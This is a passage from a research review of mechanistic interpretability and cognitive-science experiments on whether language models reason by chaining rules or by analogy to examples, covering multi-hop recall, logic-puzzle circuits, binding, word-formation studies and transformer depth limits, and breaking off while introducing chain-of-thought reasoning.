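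In the most telling test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the shortcut, changing the state would have made no difference. However, the substitution was less straightforward than replacing a value in a rule, because some places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

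One prompt can show that a model takes an intermediate step, but not how often it does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, reports a test of newer models on 50 two-step questions. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the model's activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across all the questions, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku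 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures are hard to interpret because the model may have used a shortcut or the swap may have been imprecise.

The direction for "spider" might also have contained a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap could have changed the number directly. To check, the researchers compared swapping intermediates with swapping answers. Swapping intermediates took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

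A longer calculation showed the same order. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The directions for 21, 42 and 49 grew stronger together at first, but 21 reached the top of the ranking before 42, and 42 before 49.

### When the answer appears before the intermediate step

In longer chains of facts, the final answer can appear in the model's activations before an intermediate one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions that link two, three or four facts. To see which names an activation could produce, they copied it from one layer into a separate prompt and checked what the model then wrote. On two-step questions, the intermediate name became readable first, as expected if the model chains facts. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, in activations at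 the end of the question. The first intermediate name became readable later, at layer 5.6 on average, in activations at the subject's name.

A program that derives each fact from the previous one could not produce this order. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, across several positions, and that attention in later layers extracts the relevant one. On this view, a sequence such as Dallas, Texas, Austin is the most prominent pattern in this broader recall. Their measurements of early layers are noisy, though they found the inversion in four-step questions with and without filtering. The method also lets the model continue to process the copied activation, so a name readable at layer 4 may not have been fully formed there.

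The two accounts are compatible. A shortcut can make an answer available early while an intermediate fact still affects which answer the model gives. But given this result, we can't safely assume that each step of a chain has its own layer.

### A circuit for "A or B implies C"

Questions about cities and animals mix reasoning with knowledge of the world. To study reasoning more directly, *A Implies B* (Hong et al., 2024) used puzzles that include all the rules and facts needed to solve them. In one puzzle, C is true if either A or B is, and E is true if D is. Given that A and D are true and B is false, the model must determine whether C is true.

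Each prompt began with a few solved examples, so the model answered with a short proof: "A is true. A or B implies C; C is true." The researchers studied how the model chose the first word of the proof, "A". To choose it, the model must have already found the rule about C, ignored the one about E, checked the two relevant facts and picked the true one. When the models got such puzzles wrong, their first word was already wrong.

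They changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first word from "A" to "D", and copied activations between the two versions. In Gemma 2 9B, a few attention heads carried most of the effect. They fall into four groups, and a typical head from each shows what the group does:

- A rule-locating head in layer 19 puts more than 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the rule that the question asks about.
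- A mover head in layer 23 carries information about that rule from the question to the last token before the answer.
- A fact-processing head in layer 26 puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence that states the relevant fact.
- A decision head in layer 30 puts about 80% of its attention on the letter that should begin the proof.

The language model does little with the rules and facts until it has read the question. This resembles MYCIN's usual method of working back from a possible conclusion.

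To test whether these groups are enough on their own, the researchers ran 13 heads normally from the question onwards and fixed every other attention head at its value from the version that asks about E. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right first word, where 1 is its usual preference and −1 is an equally strong preference for the answer to the other question:

| Heads left to run normally | Preference for the right answer |
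|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All but the mover heads | −0.40 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 |
| None | −1.00 |

All four groups are therefore necessary, and together they are nearly sufficient. But the two versions of the puzzle differ only in the question, so the test can identify the parts that respond to the question but not the earlier processing of the rules and facts, which is the same in both versions.

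Mistral 7B has a similar circuit. Gemma 2 27B also has the four groups, plus heads that respond to "and" and "or", but it works less sequentially. Some of its fact-processing heads affect the answer directly, bypassing the decision heads. It was the most accurate of the three models, scoring 86% on a puzzle set that included both "and" and "or". On puzzles with only "or", Gemma 2 9B scored about 83% and Mistral about 70%.

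Hong and colleagues also trained transformers with only three layers, which solved these puzzles with nearly perfect accuracy. The parts of these smaller models were harder to separate, and a partial answer was already readable in the second layer. A model evidently doesn't need a tidy sequence of steps to be reliable on this task.

### Facts first, then the expression

These puzzles test only a few kinds of rule. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and Pan (2026) tested 11 kinds on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and repeated key experiments on the 14B version. A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", where ¬ means "not". Since B is false, "not B" is true, so the correct next word is "True". The harder prompts define an intermediate variable, such as C in "A is True, B is False, C is A and B, D is True,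 C or D is". The model had to answer immediately.

The researchers switched off the feed-forward layers one at a time, separately for each part of the prompt. The tokens stating the facts depended most on layers 0 to 8, and the tokens in the logical expression depended most on layers 10 to 16. The last token, "is", depended on a few higher layers and one middle layer. When the researchers copied activations between prompts, they found that information collected at the ends of segments, first at the truth value, then at the closing bracket, and finally at "is".

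Some of this order follows from the transformer's design. The facts come first in the prompt and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the tokens that state the facts can't take the expression into account. More surprisingly, these tokens kept influencing the answer deep into the network. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model repeatedly uses the original facts. By contrast, a program that evaluated the expression step by step could discard A and B once it had computed C.

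The two logic studies disagree about the feed-forward layers. In *A Implies B*, all but the first of these layers mattered little. The studies may disagree because they intervened on the model in different ways. Changing the question affects only the parts of the model that respond to it, while switching off a layer removes everything that layer does, including work that doesn't depend on the question.

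Both sets of puzzles are small and artificial, partly because copying activations position by position requires pairs of prompts that differ by a single change. Researchers also tend to study problems the model can solve. Chen and colleagues wrote 370 items and kept the 224 on which Qwen3-8B answered both versions correctly. Even among the one-step items, the model got both versions right on only 42 of 74, whereas a few lines of ordinary code would solve them all. Neither set includes numerical thresholds or ordinary prose, and a model must handle both to apply the preeclampsia criteria to a patient's notes.

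### Recalling facts and reasoning over them

A rule-based system separates its knowledge base from its inference engine. Some evidence suggests that language models develop a partial version of this separation without being designed to.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, compared the activations of Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions and on reasoning tasks such as working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences. They then disabled the components that were most specific to each kind of task:

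| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

The pattern is clear, but there were only 30 prompts of each kind, so a 15% drop amounts to four or five answers. The researchers also describe early layers as specialising in recall and deep ones in reasoning, yet in their stability check they classed only layers 1, 2 and 18 as consistently specialised for reasoning.

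Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, reached a related result by editing weights. They divided the feed-forward weights of OLMo 2 7B into components and ranked them by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when a component changes. Average curvature is high for components the model relies on for many kinds of text and near zero for those it uses for only a few memorised passages. In one layer, memorised passages activated the flatter half of the components 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly than memorised passages did.

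Removing the flat components made the model reproduce much less of its training text. The model also got worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic, but not at finding facts in a passage it had been given, and its logical reasoning stayed about the same or improved. The drop in arithmetic fits the evidence that models add partly by looking up combinations such as "6 plus 9", which is more like recalling a memorised fact than following a general procedure.

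The July 2026 experiments with word directions complicate the division between recall and reasoning. When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at every position across many layers of Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification were essentially unaffected. According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts doesn't need these directions, but scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also dropped considerably. The dividing line may be between producing an answer and only recognising one, rather than between recall and reasoning.

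Most real questions require both knowledge and reasoning. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) place 24 benchmarks on a continuum by how much a model must transform the information it retrieves, and caution that earlier findings don't imply a strict separation. These experiments support at most partial specialisation.

### Keeping track of which value belongs to which name

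A general rule contains variables. To apply "if x is pregnant and x has new hypertension, test x's urine" to a ward of patients, a system has to record which blood pressure belongs to which patient. A rule engine does this by assigning a value to x. Researchers use the term "binding" for the equivalent in a language model, and they usually study it with lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?"

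Earlier studies of short lists suggested that models find the answer by position: "pie" is in the second pair, so the answer is the name in the second pair. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights and found two other mechanisms at work as well. One of their pairs of prompts separates all three:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
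- Alternative: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the alternative into the original, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. If this activation encodes a position ("the second pair"), the model should answer "jam". If it encodes the name in the question ("whatever goes with Ann"), the model should answer "ale". If it points directly to the answer ("pie"), the model should find that word in the original list and answer "pie". Without the intervention, the model answers "tea", so each mechanism predicts a different word.

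All three mechanisms affected the models' answers. In lists of 20 pairs, position almost entirely determined the answer for pairs at the beginning and end. It accounted for only about 20% of the results for pairs in the middle, where its signal spread over neighbouring pairs and the other two mechanisms had more influence. The three signals add to the logits of the words they favour and can suppress one another. A formula combining all three matched the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

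The model needs the direct pointer because attention only passes information from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the model can attach information about Tim to "tea", but not information about tea to "Tim". So to answer "Who loves tea?", it can't find the name by searching for one marked with "tea". An earlier step has to find the pair and pass on a pointer to "Tim".

Models can therefore apply a pattern to new names, as a rule with variables does. But a variable in a rule engine has exactly one value, while a model's answer depends on three clues that vary in strength, one of which becomes imprecise in the middle of a long list. The tasks follow fixed templates, although the combined formula also worked when the researchers put unrelated text between the pairs.

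The rule can be implicit. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), researchers gave Gemma 2 27B pairs of items connected by an unstated intermediate and asked it to complete a new pair. The model was highly accurate after 20 examples, and the researchers found evidence that it first inferred the intermediate.

### Reuse, coverage and branching

Once MYCIN had derived a conclusion, any rule that needed it could use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether a model's intermediate results are equally reusable by replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in several prompts, including "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". After the same swap, the model gave China's capital for the first prompt and its language for the second. But across countries, months, animals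 and number words, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Some intermediate results are therefore available to many later operations, but this evidence doesn't show that all of them are.

The greatest difference from a rule system is in coverage. If an engine holds every fact in a chain and the rules that connect them, it will reach the conclusion. Liu and colleagues recorded which separate facts each model knew, so their counts show how often a model that knew every fact in a chain also answered the combined question:

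| Facts in the chain | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 59% |
| 3 | 27% | 41% |
| 4 | 19% | 41% |

Newer models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions whose answers a model is unlikely to guess or have memorised, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without writing out any steps, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini got 34% of the three-step questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini's two-step and three-step scores were achieved with meaningless filler after each question. Without the filler, they fell to 46% and 18%. There is a small chance that Gemini reasoned in text that the test couldn't detect.

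Much of the difficulty seems to be retrieving the facts. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the two- and three-step problems and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Models were also better at adding up several recalled numbers than at chaining together as many facts. This fits the architecture, since a transformer can look up separate facts in parallel, but each step in a chain needs the result of the one before.

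How a model learned a fact also affects whether it can combine that fact with another. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on invented facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two of those facts but could combine one with a fact they already knew. In a rule engine, by contrast, every rule can use a fact once it is in the knowledge base, regardless of its origin.

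Models can also use several paths at once, whereas a decision tree follows only one. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the route through Texas and the shortcut at the same time, and the models in the binding study combined three ways of finding a word. Some internal choices are still close to either/or. In the July 2026 paper, the researchers blended the starting vectors of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. This resembles a test in a decision tree, but the model runs the same layers in either case.

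## Whether models generalise by rule or by resemblance to examples

A rule covers new cases because its conditions mention only general features. MYCIN's rule about *Bacteroides* applied to any organism that met its three conditions. A system without rules can also handle a new case by comparing it with stored examples. A doctor who had never read the criteria for preeclampsia might still recognise it because a patient resembled several earlier patients who had it.

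The two methods often give the same answer. For example, a rule that turns "-able" into "-ability" changes the invented adjective "tegornable" into the noun "tegornability". Comparing it with "available", "readable" and similar words gives the same result, because most of them form their nouns that way. A language model that produces "tegornability" might therefore be using either method. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the two methods give different answers.

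### The past-tense debate

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a small neural network that converted English verbs to the past tense without explicit rules, and argued that people may not use such rules either. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a rebuttal in 1988. According to *Are we there yet?* (2019), they held that people form regular past tenses such as "walked" by rule but memorise irregular ones such as "sang", and occasionally extend the irregular patterns to similar verbs by analogy. The 1986 network performed poorly, giving a wrong or ambiguous form for 37 of 86 test verbs, according to *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) reports that newer networks overcome many of the criticisms, but it sets aside whether networks learn rules. Higher accuracy couldn't settle that question, because a network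 with a good enough memory for similar verbs would also produce "walked".

### Two hundred invented adjectives

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied how English speakers form nouns from adjectives, a less regular part of the language. Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" are less predictable, so a rule and a set of remembered examples can predict different endings for them.

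The researchers chose the model GPT-J because its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public. This allowed them to fit two much simpler programs to adjectives and nouns from the same text:

- The rule-based program finds patterns that words share, merges them into more general rules, and scores each rule by how often it holds. It gives a new adjective the ending that the best-scoring applicable rule prescribes.
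- The example-based program stores all the words. It adds up a new adjective's similarity to every stored adjective that takes "-ity", does the same for "-ness", and picks the ending with the larger total.

Each program had one version that counted every word once and another that counted every occurrence. The difference can reverse a prediction. Suppose a new adjective has a similarity of 0.3 to each of two stored adjectives that take "-ity", and 0.4 to one that takes "-ness". If each word counts once, "-ity" wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the "-ness" noun occurs 1,500 times in the text and the two "-ity" nouns occur 100 times each, counting every occurrence makes "-ness" win by 600 to 60.

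Hofmann and colleagues then generated 50 invented adjectives for each of the four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. They recorded which noun GPT-J made more probable, using 12 different prompts. The table gives the share of cases in which each program chose the same noun as GPT-J:

| Ending | Invented example | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Examples, each word once | Examples, every occurrence |
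|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | friquish | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | cormasive | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| -ous | momogorous | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

The programs tie exactly on the regular endings, so those results can't show whether GPT-J uses rules or examples. The example-based program that counts every occurrence agrees with GPT-J on "-ous" significantly more often than any other program does. It also scores highest on "-ive", but its lead over the better rule-based version, 0.688 to 0.662, is not statistically significant.

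The programs can give different answers for an invented adjective such as "pepulative". Under the strongest applicable rule, adjectives in "-tive" take "-ity". But one of the closest real words is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 times for "manipulativity". The example-based program that counts occurrences picks "-ness", and so does GPT-J.

The example-based program's advantage over the rule-based one depends on this counting. When both programs count each word once, the rule-based one agrees with GPT-J more often on both irregular endings. Even the best program disagrees with GPT-J on about three in ten of these adjectives, compared with about half for random guessing. The experiment is good evidence that frequent, similar words influence GPT-J, but neither program is a close model of it.

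GPT-J might still have used rules for the regular endings alone. To test this, the researchers took real adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two possible nouns, and measured how much more probable GPT-J made that noun than the alternative. For all ten endings they tested and every prompt, the gap was wider for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred ten times or fewer. If a rule generated all the nouns in "-ishness", for example, the frequency of each one shouldn't matter.

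Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J uses no rule for any of the endings, but their result doesn't quite establish this. It shows that memory of individual words affects the scores, but a transformer adds up many influences, and a general tendency to put "-ness" after "-ish" could be one of them. The result does count against a rule that works alone, like the one Pinker and Prince proposed for people's regular verbs.

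GPT-J is also a base model, trained only to continue text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that findings about reasoning in base models may not carry over to models trained to follow instructions, because a base model produces likely text whether or not it is correct. This objection applies less to word endings, which often have no single correct answer. GPT-4, which was trained to follow instructions, also matched the programs that count occurrences better than those that count words.

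### Examples in the weights and examples in the prompt

A language model can draw on the training examples that shaped its weights and on examples in the prompt. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether it generalises from both in the same way.

In an invented version of their test, a red square and a red circle are each labelled "dax", a blue circle is labelled "wif", and the model must label a blue square. Colour alone explains all three labels, so the simplest rule gives "wif". But the blue square is as similar overall to the red square as to the blue circle, so a system that compares whole examples should choose "dax" about as often as "wif".

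The researchers first trained small transformers from scratch on a numerical version. The transformers always followed the rule when the examples were part of the training data, but split their answers evenly when the examples were in the prompt. A language model with 70 billion weights, tested with words for shapes and colours, was partly rule-like even with examples in the prompt. A model with 7 billion weights was less rule-like, and one with 1 billion was hardly so at all. Small transformers could also learn to follow rules in the prompt if their training required it, so the researchers suggested that large models learn to do this from rule-like patterns in language.

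GPT-J's knowledge of adjectives is in its weights, yet it didn't behave like the small transformers. One likely reason is that their training data contained a perfect rule, while English has no simple rule for "-ive" or "-ous". But a perfect rule in the data isn't always enough. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) trained language models further on arithmetic and similar problems, leaving out some cases. Accuracy fell on test problems that resembled the missing cases, which should not have happened if the models had learned the rule. *MIRAGE* (2024) reports a similar dependence on examples in the prompt that resemble the test problem, across several models and tasks.

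### Copying the nearest example or combining definitions

All of these experiments used models that are now old. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, ran a sharper test on 17 models, including some newer ones. One of their prompts defines four endings for made-up words: "small" adds "-il", "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". It then shows three combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to supply the missing one, "big many wug". A model that combines the definitions will answer "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the endings of the closest example will answer "wug-or-um". Every prompt has new words and endings, so a model can't answer from memory.

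The researchers measured the copied form's share of the two answers' combined probability. If a model gives the copied form 3% and the correct form 1%, for instance, the share is 0.75. Six models gave the copied form a share of at least 0.70, eight gave it at most 0.30, and three fell in between. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the definitions, so the link between size and rule-like behaviour in the 2022 study doesn't hold across differently trained models.

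To find out what controlled the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention from the answer position to one part of the prompt at a time. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the ending of the closest example had about twice the effect of blocking the word "many". In the models that combined definitions, blocking "many" had several times the effect of blocking the example's ending.

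A single model can change from one behaviour to the other during training. In OLMo-2-7B, "many" became more influential than the closest example between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens. The model did not choose the right form from four options more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, or write it without being given options until about 3.6 trillion. In most of the other training runs the researchers examined, the model never began to choose correctly.

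When researchers trained a small model to stop attending to the closest example, it still never wrote the correct form, so copying doesn't seem to have been hiding an ability to combine endings. Training on documents that define endings and then use them did produce the correct form. These results suggest that a model can learn to apply stated rules to new combinations, but only with a great deal of relevant training.

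### A new sound and a new verb

Other tests from 2026 concern grammar rules that models learn from ordinary text. English speakers choose "a" or "an" by the sound of the next word, not its spelling, so they say "an hour" but "a university". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) looked for this distinction in the vectors that three small models assign to tokens. They trained a classifier on words such as "apple" and "banana", whose spelling matches their sound, and tested it on the exceptions. It was right on 41 of 41 for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. The information lay along a single direction, and when they removed it, a new classifier did no better than chance on ordinary words.

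Kim and Lee then created 500 artificial tokens with vectors like those of real words and varied them only along this direction. As the vectors moved from the consonant side to the vowel side, the models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an". The models could not have memorised an article for these tokens, so they must have generalised from a feature that many words share. The researchers call this "rule-like" and say their experiments can't show whether the model applies a symbolic rule. An example-based system that compared words only by their first sound would behave the same way. The preference for "a" was also stronger than the preference for "an", which fits the fact that more English words start with a consonant than with a vowel.

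Models seem to generalise grammar less well when meaning doesn't help. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and models an invented verb in active sentences such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___", then tested it in the passive. In one experiment the subjects were white things and the objects were red things, a pairing that fits no English verb. People placed the nouns about as accurately in passive sentences as in active ones, but every model did worse in the passive. When the subjects were people and the objects were drinks, so that "blorked" could resemble "drank" or "sipped", some models no longer did worse in the passive.

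This supports the view that the models extended the verb by analogy with familiar ones, but the comparison has limits. The largest model had only 2.8 billion weights. Wilson and Frank also excluded 38 of their 118 human participants, mostly because they hadn't learned the active pattern well enough. Finally, the models learned the verb through further training, and might have done better with "blorked" in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models drew logical conclusions much better from statements in a prompt than from the same statements learned through further training.

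### Stochastic parrots and invented languages

In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine pieces of text by probability without understanding them. The phrase now stands for several claims. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong one, that word co-occurrence and similar surface patterns can explain everything a model does. They described invented languages to the models in which following the instructions would produce very unlikely text, and gave no examples of correct output. They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen.

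The researchers used one set of tasks to test whether models merely echo unusual text. They requested an ordinary English story, then an ordinary story with a list of rare letter pairs in the prompt, and finally a story in a language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 0% of all letter pairs for the first request, 0.2% for the second and 57% for the third. Seeing the pairs therefore had some effect, but far less than being told to use them. For Llama, the only model not trained to follow instructions, the results of the second and third requests weren't reliably different.

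The hardest task was a translation with about 17 constraints. The answer had to use digits and punctuation marks that the prompt didn't contain. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the answer key, Qwen typically scored 0.65 when it could write out its thinking first. No other system, including Qwen with thinking switched off, scored above about 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. On an easier translation task, all the models at least came closer to the key than random strings did.

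These results refute the strong claim, because some models produced the correct output even though familiar word patterns favoured a different one. They also show that familiar patterns still constrain models. On the hardest task, almost all the evidence for rule-following comes from a model that wrote out intermediate steps.

### How people compare

People, often the implied standard in this debate, don't always reason by abstract rules either. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems. In one, a drink or a dish is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to decide whether the food gets warmer or colder. When the item was coffee, 79% of people correctly answered "colder", but fewer than 1% did when it was stew, which was also on the table. The models' answers varied with the food in a similar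 way.

People answered 71% of the main set of problems correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, but some weaker models made errors more like people's. The errors of gemma-4-12b, which scored 61%, were the closest match.

The researchers then examined attention heads. Some heads affected the answer mainly when a relation changed, such as "north of" to "south of". Others responded mainly to details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the object to the north was a painting or a mountain. Disabling the heads that responded to irrelevant details quickly made gemma-4-12b less like people. Disabling the heads that responded to relations had less effect than disabling heads at random. The same pattern appeared across the 15 models they analysed this way.

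Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. The stew problem may exaggerate this reliance, because someone who mentions a stew and then a stove probably means that Ali is heating the stew. "Warmer" could therefore be a sensible guess about what the writer meant. The intervention also explains why models resemble people, but not how the most accurate models get more answers right. The researchers couldn't inspect those models.

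Models can also rely more on rules than people do. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a game in which players see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. Given only 15, people accepted multiples of 5 and numbers close to 15, while OpenAI's o1-mini accepted little besides 15. When the researchers fitted a statistical model to the answers, the weight on mathematical rules, as opposed to closeness, was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. Other models, including GPT-4o, were less systematic in following either rules or closeness.

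Hofmann and colleagues collected judgements on invented adjectives from 22 English speakers. The example-based program that counts each word once, however common it is, matched these judgements best. GPT-J agreed with the majority of people in 63% of cases for adjectives ending in "-ive" and 50% for those ending in "-ous", while GPT-4 agreed in only 44% and 40%. People may therefore compare examples too, but give common words less extra weight than the models do.

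### What would count against each view

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) defend a version of the surface-statistics view. They argue that models generate text from learned associations, and that this text looks like reasoning because the models learned from human writing that contains reasoning. Correct answers to "big many wug" are evidence against this view if it means that models can only reproduce familiar patterns of words. The view could instead count any procedure that training produces as a "learned association", but then no behaviour could be evidence against it, and it couldn't be used to predict where models will fail.

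Others reject the parrot comparison more broadly. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls it "an insult to people's intelligence". *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models can learn reasoning as a behaviour by imitating and refining what successful reasoners do, without necessarily understanding all the concepts involved. It adds that portraying models as harmless parrots could weaken public demand for regulation.

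Zimmerman and colleagues hold that statistical learning can produce genuine abstractions, though not necessarily human-like ones. In the experiments above, irrelevant details, word frequency and missing training cases all affected models' answers, so the claim that models apply abstract rules regardless of content is false, at least for those models and tasks.

A mixture of rules and resemblance fits the evidence best. Studdiford and Lupyan found attention heads of both kinds in the same models, and the neurons that help a model add numbers combine rule-like conditions with graded influence. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue that language itself is a mixture. They say speakers know a vast network of patterns that depend on context, similarity and frequency, and that strict rules are only the extreme case. The meaning of "green",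 for example, depends on the noun: a green cube is both green and a cube, but green tea is more yellow than green. If they are right, a model that breaks a strict rule of grammar may be using language much as people do. This defence doesn't extend to arithmetic or logic, where they agree that rules are essential. Many researchers have expected more of models. In a survey of 79 specialists that they cite, 87% thought language models weren't good enough at building meanings from parts, and 39% thought explicit symbolic rules were necessary.

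The mixture view is weak because it can accommodate almost any result. It becomes testable if it predicts rule-like behaviour where a model trained extensively on a consistent pattern, and example-like behaviour where the data vary. It would count against the view if a model often departed from a pattern that had no exceptions in its training data. GPT-J did so only rarely. Its training data, the Pile, has 1,502 nouns in "-ishness" and none in "-ishity", yet with one of the 12 prompts GPT-J preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity".

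## How written reasoning adds step-by-step procedure

In the hardest of the invented-language tasks, Qwen did well only when it could write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, but a model that uses its own text as input can perform more steps in sequence for as long as it keeps writing.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

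An inference engine that needs 10,000 rules to reach a conclusion applies them one after another. A transformer can do a huge amount of work in parallel, but its fixed depth limits how many steps it can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

Computer scientists describe this limit with circuits. Here, unlike in earlier sections, a circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which turns its input bits (zeros and ones) into one output bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some fixed power of that length, and the depth cannot grow.

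Majority gates make shallow circuits good at weighing evidence. A decision tree needs fifteen leaves to express the screening rule "at least two of five moderate risk factors", but a circuit needs only one majority gate. The gate receives the five factors plus two inputs fixed at 1, so when two factors are present, four of its seven inputs are 1, a majority.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a standard transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers in a single pass. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the proof constructs a small circuit for each operation in a layer, then joins the layers' circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed and each has constant depth, the whole circuit has constant depth. It needs majority gates because attention takes averages.

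The theorem assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers and doesn't reread anything it has written. It also assumes that the number of bits in each value grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the text adds only a few bits. Real models keep the number of bits fixed, which is stricter. The theorem's treatment of rounding is less realistic. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that the proof adds a list of numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after every addition. For models that round after every addition and use a fixed number of bits, they proved a tighter limit: on long enough inputs, a single pass can't even determine whether the number of ones is odd or even.

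Reasoning with if-then rules is one of the problems that probably lie outside TC0. The problem is to decide whether a given set of Horn clauses can all be true together. A Horn clause is in effect a rule whose conditions are joined by "and" and lead to a single conclusion. A program can solve the problem by forward chaining, which means deriving everything that follows from the clauses and looking for a contradiction. By Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, no transformer can solve it exactly in one pass for inputs of every length, unless TC0 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Almost nobody expects that to be true, though it hasn't been ruled out.

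The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. It doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail, so a model may still be able to chain a few rules, or a few dozen, in one pass.

### How writing a step down lifts the limit

Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups, and a model is told to swap cups 2 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 5 and 1. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, it produces "4, 4, 5, 1". To write each number, it needs only the previous position and the next swap. The rule is that if the ball is under one of the two cups being swapped, it moves to the other, and otherwise it stays where it is.

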